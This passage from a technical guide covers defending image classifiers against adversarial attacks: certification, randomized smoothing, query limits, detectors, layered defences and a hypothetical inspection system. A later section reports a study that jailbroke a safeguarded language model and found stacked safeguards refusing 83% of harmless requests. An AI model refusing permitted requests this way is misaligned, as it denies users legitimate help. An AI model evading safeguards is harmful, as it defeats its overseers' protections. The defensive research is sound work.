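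| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

These shares are not certified accuracies. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tasks, the benchmark organisers removed images that a basic method could already prove robust, so the remaining images are harder than average.

Some of the 18 tasks in the last row let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most of the calculation fixed. Others let the attacker change all 150,528 values, but by so little that certification is still easy. The row therefore does not show that an owner can certify a network of 138 million parameters against ordinary attacks.

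Transformers are still difficult to verify at a two-thousandth of that size. The ones in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of clean images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reportedly produced proofs for all 200 of these tasks. This result is hard to check because the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly every image with a known counterexample.

Whether these tools can verify a model depends on its number of inputs as well as its number of parameters. They can verify a small neural network that detects fraud from 30 features, but not a fine-tuned ResNet-50 or vision transformer that has to withstand changes of up to 8/255 on full-size photographs.

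### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing does not look inside the network, so it works with one of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which most later work relies. The steps below use the settings of Carmon and colleagues, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25:

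1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 10,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that answer.
3. Calculate a value p that the answer's true share of the vote exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 50%, give the answer with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise decline to answer.

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point that is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. To establish p = 0.99, about 99.3% of the 10,000 copies have to agree.

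The radius is a Euclidean distance. An attacker who moves the image by a distance s moves the centre of the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The votes fall fastest if the border between the two answers is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that worst case, the share of votes after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹:

| Distance moved | Smallest possible share of votes |
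| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.58 | 50% |

No classifier with the same starting share can lose votes faster, so the majority survives every change shorter than 0.58.

A radius of 0.58 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows each one to change by 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.4/255. The certificate also does not cover turning a single colour pixel from black to white, which is a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73. Guaranteeing the answer against changes of 8/255 to every value would require R = 12.2. With p = 0.99, this takes noise of σ = 5.2, about five times the entire range from black to white. The guarantee per value is larger for smaller images. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.58 guarantees 2.7/255 per value.

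Adding more copies does not help much. Even if every copy votes the same way, a finite number of votes can only show that p is close to 1. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is:

| Unanimous copies | Largest R |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

More noise raises these limits in proportion, but it also hides more of the image, so fewer copies get the right answer.

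Certifying 300 test images with 10,100 copies each takes about three million forward passes, roughly as many as a full run of ten-step adversarial training on 1,500 images. The certificate applies only to the vote over those copies, so an owner who deploys the network alone has no guarantee.

### Borrowing a denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Carmon and colleagues used a version of TRADES that replaces the attack with random noise. Adding unlabelled images raised their certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

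*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a separately trained denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, so that each noisy copy is cleaned before the classifier votes. The proof applies to the denoiser and classifier as one system. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a public diffusion model as the denoiser and a public image classifier, with no further training of either. It certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had reached.

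This method has similar parts to DiffPure, which has no proof that small changes cannot alter the answer. But here the owner adds noise of a known size to each copy of the input and counts thousands of votes. Denoising each copy in a single step keeps the amount of computation manageable.

This approach looks ideal for an owner with little data, since no part of the system has to learn robustness from the labelled images. The guarantee holds however bad the denoiser is. A poor denoiser cannot make a certificate false, but it lowers the share of correct votes, which shrinks the certified radius or makes the system decline to answer.

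The owner's gain depends on whether the images resemble the denoiser's training images. The 71% comes from photographs of everyday objects, with a denoiser and a classifier both trained on very large collections of such photographs. A factory has no denoiser or classifier trained on that many images of its own parts.

Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, so it obscures fine details even more than DiffPure's 100 noising steps do. If half the parts had the hairline crack from the earlier example, an ideal observer would judge only about 69% of noisy copies correctly, and no denoiser can do better.

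Smoothing with a borrowed denoiser is therefore worth trying when the classes differ in large, visible features and the pictures are ordinary photographs, such as the insurer's images of damaged cars. A first test takes little compute. The owner adds the noise to a few hundred validation images, runs the denoiser and the existing classifier once on each, and checks the accuracy for each class. If accuracy has collapsed for the class that matters, there is no point in running 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

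### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes it is defined for, so a proof for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel does not cover a sticker, a rotation or different lighting. Verifiers can handle other changes if someone can express them as ranges of numbers. One benchmark in the competition covers small camera movements, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 tasks. But those movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a real camera.

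Certified accuracy is also an average over a particular test set. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the old percentage no longer applies. The hospital can still compute a certificate for each new scan, because doing so doesn't require a label, but the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

A stable answer can be wrong, and a large certified radius is sometimes proof of an error. Suppose that erasing a crack in the image of a part means changing 40 values by 10/255 each, a Euclidean distance of 0.25. If the system certifies the flawless part as "sound" with a radius of 0.58, the image with the crack lies inside that radius, so the system is guaranteed to call the cracked part sound too. A model that judges both images correctly can have a radius of at most 0.12 on at least one of them. With a per-pixel budget, the limit is 5/255, because an attacker can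 then make the two images identical. Owners whose classes differ in fine details should calculate this limit before they choose a budget, because a robustness target above it would require the model to ignore the defect.

Finally, verifiers are software, and a bug can make a reported proof wrong. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 tasks and gave one incorrect result. Vibecheck, which came second and whose developers call it "vibe-coded", gave none, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Not all of these incorrect results are false proofs, because the counts include claims of a counterexample that were not backed by a valid one. An owner can run two independent verifiers and investigate any disagreement. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

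Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but a deployed network rounds at every step, and the result can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. These rounding errors may invalidate a certificate with a tiny margin. A certificate also does not carry over to a compressed copy of the network, or to one that resizes its images differently, because those are different functions.

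### Certified accuracy with a few hundred images

Scarce training data reduces the number of inputs for which a proof exists, but it does not weaken the proof for any single input, because computing a certificate takes no training data. Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, so Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the number of training examples also applies to every certified method.

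How large the loss is with 500 or 5,000 images is unknown. The certified networks above were trained on 50,000 images (CIFAR-10) or 100,000 (TinyImageNet). TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, which is closer to what a small project might have. The best certified accuracy that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found on it was 30.67%, with 39.75% clean accuracy, at a perturbation budget of only 1/255. TinyImageNet is a hard task because it has 200 classes, so a model with two classes could do better with the same number of images per class.

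Certified training also gives up the most useful remedy for scarce data, a pretrained backbone. Its networks start from random weights chosen so that the intervals do not explode. With 1,500 images, a small network trained from scratch is likely to have poor clean accuracy even before the intervals restrict it further. Smoothing is more promising for image classifiers because it keeps the backbone and can use noisy copies of the labelled images, which require no new data. The owner can fine-tune the last layer, or all the weights, on these copies and compare the result with using a pretrained denoiser.

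Certified accuracy measured on a small test set is as uncertain as any other accuracy measured on it, but each proof is as strong as it would be in a larger set. Verification time is less of an obstacle than on the benchmarks, because verifying 300 images with a limit of 100 seconds each takes at most 8.3 hours. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 did not change their comparison of methods.

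Certificates can also be useful on live inputs, where the true label is unknown. If the system certifies a submitted photograph with a radius of 0.58, and an attacker could have changed it by at most 0.5, then the original photograph would have received the same answer. The insurer could pay such claims automatically and send the rest to an adjuster. This protects only against small perturbations, and it is practical only if most honest photographs can be certified. The owner can measure that share without new labels.

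## Combining defences and running them in production

A model's owner can decide whether hardening is worthwhile by comparing the errors it adds with those it prevents. For example, a hypothetical standard model has 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 5% on attacked ones, while its hardened version has 85% and 50%. The hardened version makes 10 more errors per 100 clean inputs and 45 fewer per 100 attacked ones.

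### When hardening pays

Raff and colleagues' break-even rule works here too, with the 45-point gain in place of the hardened model's robust accuracy. With p as the share of attacked inputs, and cₐ and cₙ as the costs of an error on an attacked and an ordinary input, hardening pays if

0.45 · cₐ · p > 0.10 · cₙ · (1 − p).

If both errors cost the same, p has to exceed 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. The threshold falls quickly as attacks become more expensive:

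| Cost of an error on an attacked input, relative to an ordinary one | Hardening pays once attacks exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% of inputs |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | 0.022% |

Few systems face attacks on 18% of their inputs, so the decision depends mostly on how much harm a successful attack does. The owner should measure both models' robust accuracy using the attacks in their threat model. If real attackers are weaker than the test attack, both models will do better than measured, and the gap between them may be larger or smaller than 45 points.

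Controls outside the model can change the answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The table gives the total harm, measured in ordinary errors.

| | Standard model | Hardened model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other control | 9,995 | 6,485 |
| A control stops 80 of the 100 attacks | 2,395 | 2,485 |

The control alone saves more than hardening alone, and once it is in place, hardening costs slightly more than it saves. This assumes that the control never blocks an honest user, but an owner should still start with the cheap controls and then work out whether the remaining attacks justify the accuracy lost to hardening.

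### Query limits and hidden scores

A black-box attacker who searches by trial and error for an image that fools the model has to query it repeatedly. The owner can limit the number of queries per user and return only a label instead of a confidence score for each class.

Both measures are weaker than they were a few years ago. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacked four commercial image-labelling services using only the top label. With changes of up to about 13/255, they changed the label on 75% to 100% of the images, and the median successful attack took 21 to 23 queries. The best earlier attack in their comparison succeeded on 33% to 83% of the images.

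They also measured how success depends on the number of queries allowed. The table shows results for an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the better of their two versions at each query limit.

| Queries allowed per image | Best earlier attack | Liu and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% |

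A limit of 1,000 queries gives this model almost no protection, while a limit of five queries stops about 80% of attacks. An attacker with several accounts can get around a per-account limit, so the owner should limit attempts per insurance claim, payment or part where possible.

These attacks counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier to achieve than a particular wrong label when a service has thousands of labels. For a model that only sorts parts into sound and defective, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong label for each part.

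Robust training makes query limits more effective. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet network and succeeded on only about half of the images within 1,000 queries.

### Returning misleading scores

Some customers need confidence scores, for example to rank results. The model's owner can alter these scores without changing the predicted label, so that an attacker who uses them to search for adversarial inputs searches in the wrong direction.

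Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, showed that an earlier defence of this kind, AAA, fails once the attacker takes it into account. On one ImageNet network, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% for one version of AAA and from 79.9% to 17.5% for another.

Their own defence changes the reported lead of the top class over the runner-up. It divides the possible leads into narrow bands, and in every other band the reported lead rises as the true lead falls. With their settings, it reports a true lead of 4.1 as 4.67, 3.1 as 0.87 and 2.6 as 1.02. An attacker who has pushed the true lead down to 3.1 will therefore reject the step to 2.6, although it brings the attack closer to success.

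In their tests, the defended networks' lowest accuracy under any of four attack tactics was between 61% and 81%, depending on the network. However, the tactic that worked best against the defence was weak even against undefended networks, leaving them with 58% to 78% accuracy, whereas the standard attack reduced them to between 2% and 15%. A better adaptive attack may well exist.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which alters the model's scores so that the direction an attacker infers from them points away from the one that would help the attack. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it reduced a standard score-based attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.9% to 33.8%.

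Two adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 30.1% of images, compared with 36.2% and 40.5% for two rival defences. But the standard attack succeeded on 33.8%, so that figure is the better estimate of what an attacker can achieve. The method doesn't change the predicted labels and adds about 15% to the running time, but it distorts the scores considerably, which matters to customers who rely on them.

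Neither defence affects an attacker who uses only the labels. If customers don't need the scores, the owner should hide them, which has no downside and protects at least as well.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial image step by step submits many nearly identical images. A stateful defence stores earlier queries and looks for these similar sequences, while a stateless one checks each query alone. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) explains that stateful detection suits images better than text because similar images have similar pixels, whereas an attacker can reword a message freely and honest users of language models also send many similar requests.

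Honest users can send similar images too. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this on Blacklight, a well-known detector that compares fingerprints of small parts of each image. Their own detector also checks how the model's confidence changes over a series of queries. In an attack, each query depends on the model's previous answers, so confidence tends to drift. With ordinary camera stills, it should go up and down without a pattern.

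The table shows how many of 100 runs each detector flagged on ImageNet. Each run had 50 queries.

| Type of run | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added each time | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stills from a fixed camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight had to either flag nearly every series of camera stills or miss more than half of the attacks. The second check avoided this trade-off in this test. In longer streams that mixed attacks with legitimate images, the new detector still had an average false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet. It took about 5 milliseconds per image and needed no graphics card.

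Adaptive attacks designed to evade detection beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images. They never succeeded against the first stage of the new detector, even with 50,000 queries. But the test used only 20 images per dataset, so the true success rate could be as high as 14%.

Attacks that need fewer queries are a bigger worry. The new detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can raise an alarm, and on ImageNet it took 45 on average. Liu and colleagues' attack often finished in about 20 queries. A randomised version of it evaded Blacklight in every test and succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries. Nobody has reported testing it against the new detector.

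These query defences can all fail against an attacker who prepares an image on a public model, because that attacker may need only one query, which looks like any other. Stopping that attack requires a more robust model or a check that does not depend on the model.

### Abstaining, human review and a second signal

A model's owner can let it decide only when its confidence is high and send the remaining inputs to a person. This catches many ordinary mistakes, but it is a weak defence on its own because an attack can make a model confidently wrong, as FGSM did on handwritten digits.

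Disagreement between two models is often a more useful reason to abstain. Suppose the owner runs both hypothetical models from the start of this section on a two-class task and acts only when they agree. On ordinary inputs, they will disagree in 10% to 20% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap, and a person decides those cases. The models will agree on a wrong answer in at most 5% of cases, compared with 15% errors for the hardened model alone. An attacker has to fool both models with the same image, so if the hardened model's true robust accuracy is 50%, attacks can succeed at most 50% of the time. The owner therefore keeps the hardened model's protection without its extra errors, but needs staff time to review the disagreements.

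Human reviewers are a good check on small perturbations, since the changes that fool a network usually leave the crack or tumour visible. They are less reliable if they see hundreds of harmless cases for every attack, or if the screen shows them the model's answer first. The system's owner can mix in a few known attacks to measure how many the reviewers catch. A limit on referrals per account prevents an attacker from flooding the review queue.

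A second signal helps most when the attacker cannot alter it in the same way as the first, as with a weight measurement or a new photograph taken by the owner's camera. A second classifier fine-tuned from the same public backbone may be vulnerable to the same attack, because the two models are likely to share weaknesses.

A model trained to combine several signals needs its own training data. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) run several text detectors on the original and reworded copies of each post. A separate network sets the weight of each answer. They train this network on data that the detectors were not trained on, because detectors look more reliable than they are on examples they have already seen. With 2,000 images, a fixed rule such as "refer the case if the models disagree" avoids setting aside training data for a combining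 model.

### Why layers that fail together add little

Suppose two layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they always fail on the same attacks, the combination still misses 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for cases in between. If the layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both miss

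m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)).

For two layers that each miss 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that both layers miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a modest correlation nearly triples the number of missed attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much layered defences help in practice by putting seven safeguards around a small language model and trying to make it answer 100 harmful requests. They repeated every attack three times.

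| Configuration | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best single safeguard, a separate model that judges requests and answers | 3% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% |
| Best of the other six safeguards, alone | 65% |
| Those six together, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| Those six together, measured | 57% |

One safeguard provided almost all of the protection. The other six combined did somewhat better than the best of those six alone, but when the researchers attacked the whole stack, they found less than half of the predicted improvement. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

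Combining the safeguards made the model less useful to honest users. It refused 8% of harmless requests without safeguards, 26% with the best safeguard alone and 83% with all seven. For 23 of the 100 harmless requests, the model refused with all seven safeguards even though none caused a refusal on its own, because the safeguards changed one another's inputs.

Much of the overlap between failures arose because some requests were easy to get past any safeguard. Similarly, some images, such as one showing a faint crack, may be hard for every classifier. Safeguards for text differ from defences for images, so the percentages do not carry over. The result is still a good reason for owners of image models to test attacks on the whole system, compare it with its best single layer, and remove any layer that does not stop additional attacks.

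### A worked case: 2,000 inspection images

Suppose a manufacturer buys metal parts from outside suppliers, who upload a photograph of each part before delivery. A model decides whether to accept the part or send it for inspection by hand. The manufacturer has 2,000 labelled photographs, 1,400 of sound parts and 600 of defective ones, and wants to use a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. The case is hypothetical, and the order of work could be as follows:

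1. Write the threat model. A dishonest supplier wants a defective part accepted and can edit the photograph. The supplier doesn't have the model's weights but can download the same public transformer. The faintest cracks are 10 grey levels darker than the metal, so a budget above 5/255 would require the model to ignore them. The manufacturer chooses 4/255.
2. Divide the data. The test set gets 150 sound and 150 defective parts, and the validation set 100 of each. That leaves 1,500 images for training, 350 of them defective. All photographs of one part stay in the same set.
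3. Restrict access. Suppliers see only "accepted" or "inspect", and each serial number allows two photographs before an inspector takes over. This needs no training data.
4. Fine-tune a standard model on clean images. It is the baseline for the break-even calculation.
5. Harden a second copy. The manufacturer starts from a robust version of the transformer and trains the last layer on attacked images, then all the weights. It compares the result with a standard backbone trained on gradually stronger attacks. It leaves out purification, which could erase cracks. It also leaves out certification. Randomized smoothing works for a transformer of this size, but it guarantees the answer only against changes far smaller than 4/255 per pixel, and its noise could hide cracks.
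6. Combine the models. The system accepts a part only if both models call it sound.
7. Attack the whole system. One attack targets both models at once, and another uses images prepared on the public transformer.
8. Run a trial. For a month, the system records its answers while inspectors continue to check every part.

If the two models reach the accuracies given at the start of this section for both sound and defective parts, the system will send 15% to 20% of sound parts to inspectors. With 1,000 sound parts a day and three minutes per inspection, that is 7.5 to 10 hours of work a day. If the manufacturer cannot spare that time, the design is impractical, however robust it is.

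A detector of similar queries is less useful here because photographs of the same type of part look alike, and a gradual change in a supplier's lighting could cause the drift in confidence that the detector flags. An attacker also can't submit a long run of images of one part, since each part has only two photographs. The manufacturer could run the detector across all accounts, but until it knows how many alarms are false, it should treat them only as a reason to investigate.

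The manufacturer should set its release criteria before the final test. The limits below are examples, and a maker of aircraft parts would need stricter ones.

| Measure | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered defective parts accepted | At most 3 of 150 |
| Sound parts sent to inspectors | At most 30 of 150 |
| Attacked defective parts accepted by the whole system | At most 75 of 150 |
| Defective parts accepted when the attacker may change pixels without limit | All 150, or the attack is faulty |
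| Delay | 99% of answers within two seconds |
| Fallback | Staff have practised switching to inspection by hand |

These tests leave considerable uncertainty. If the system accepts 3 of 150 unaltered defective parts (2%), the true rate could be about 5%. If it accepts 75 of 150 attacked ones, the interval is 50% ± 8 points.

Half of the attacked parts get through, but a dishonest supplier still risks discovery because the other half go to inspectors, who can see the defects. The manufacturer should keep the hardened model's weights private, because without them the supplier cannot be sure which photographs will work. It should also inspect a random 5% of accepted parts on delivery. If 50 defective parts have been accepted, the chance of finding at least one this way is 92%.

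If the system misses a criterion, inspectors continue to check every part and use the model only to choose which parts to check first. As a compromise, the manufacturer can allow automatic acceptance only for cheap parts that cannot cause an accident. If trouble starts after release, the manufacturer should suspend automatic acceptance for the affected supplier, or for all suppliers if the cause is unclear. Returning to an older model helps if an update was faulty, but it may make an attack easier.

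### Upkeep after release

For every suspected attack, the owner should keep the file exactly as it arrived, since resizing or compressing it may destroy the perturbation. The log should also record the account, the time, both models' raw scores, the versions of the models and preprocessing, and what an inspector later found. Without the inspector's finding, the owner cannot tell an attack from an ordinary mistake and might retrain on wrong labels.

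There will be few confirmed attacks. Suppose the manufacturer finds 12. Adding eight of them to 1,500 training images changes little, because they make up only 0.5% of the set. Repeating each one 50 times raises their share to 21%, but the model will probably memorise those eight images.

A better approach is to work out what the attacker changed and apply the same kind of change, with varying strength and position, to all 350 defective training images. The owner then trains on these new images, the originals and the usual computed attacks, and keeps the remaining four real attacks for testing. If those four come from a different supplier or a later date than the other eight, they are a better test of whether the defence works on new attacks. Four images are enough to reveal an obvious failure but too few to establish a success rate.

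The retrained model also has to pass the earlier tests again, because a fix for one attack may weaken it against others. The owner has to repeat the tests after any change to the model, image size, compression, decision threshold or the software that runs the model. Each new version needs new attacks computed against it.

A short PGD attack on the validation images is enough to reject a bad version quickly, but the full test should come before release. Repeated use makes a test set less reliable, so images of newly inspected parts should gradually replace the old ones. The owner should also repeat the full test when a much better attack appears, even if the system has not changed. For example, a query limit that looked adequate in 2023 may not be enough against the attacks of 2026.

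Between tests, a few routine measurements show whether the system still works:

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More referrals from every supplier | Faulty update or new type of part | Compare recent images with the training set |
| More referrals from one supplier | New camera, poor quality or attempted attacks | Inspect all of that supplier's parts for a while |
| The two models disagree more often | An attack that fools only one of them, or changed images | Examine the disagreements by hand |
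| Inspectors find defects in accepted parts | Falling accuracy or a successful attack | Suspend automatic acceptance and test again |
| Answers take longer | More traffic, or a new layer that is too slow | Add capacity or remove the layer, then test again |

Clean accuracy needs a separate check through random inspections, because nobody sees the true label of a part that the system accepts automatically. If 200 randomly chosen accepted parts contain no defects, the true defect rate among accepted parts is probably below 1.5%. Inspectors' findings on referred parts show how often the system rejects sound ones. When there are enough inspections, the owner should calculate both figures separately for each supplier and type of part, since a good average can hide a failure in a small group.
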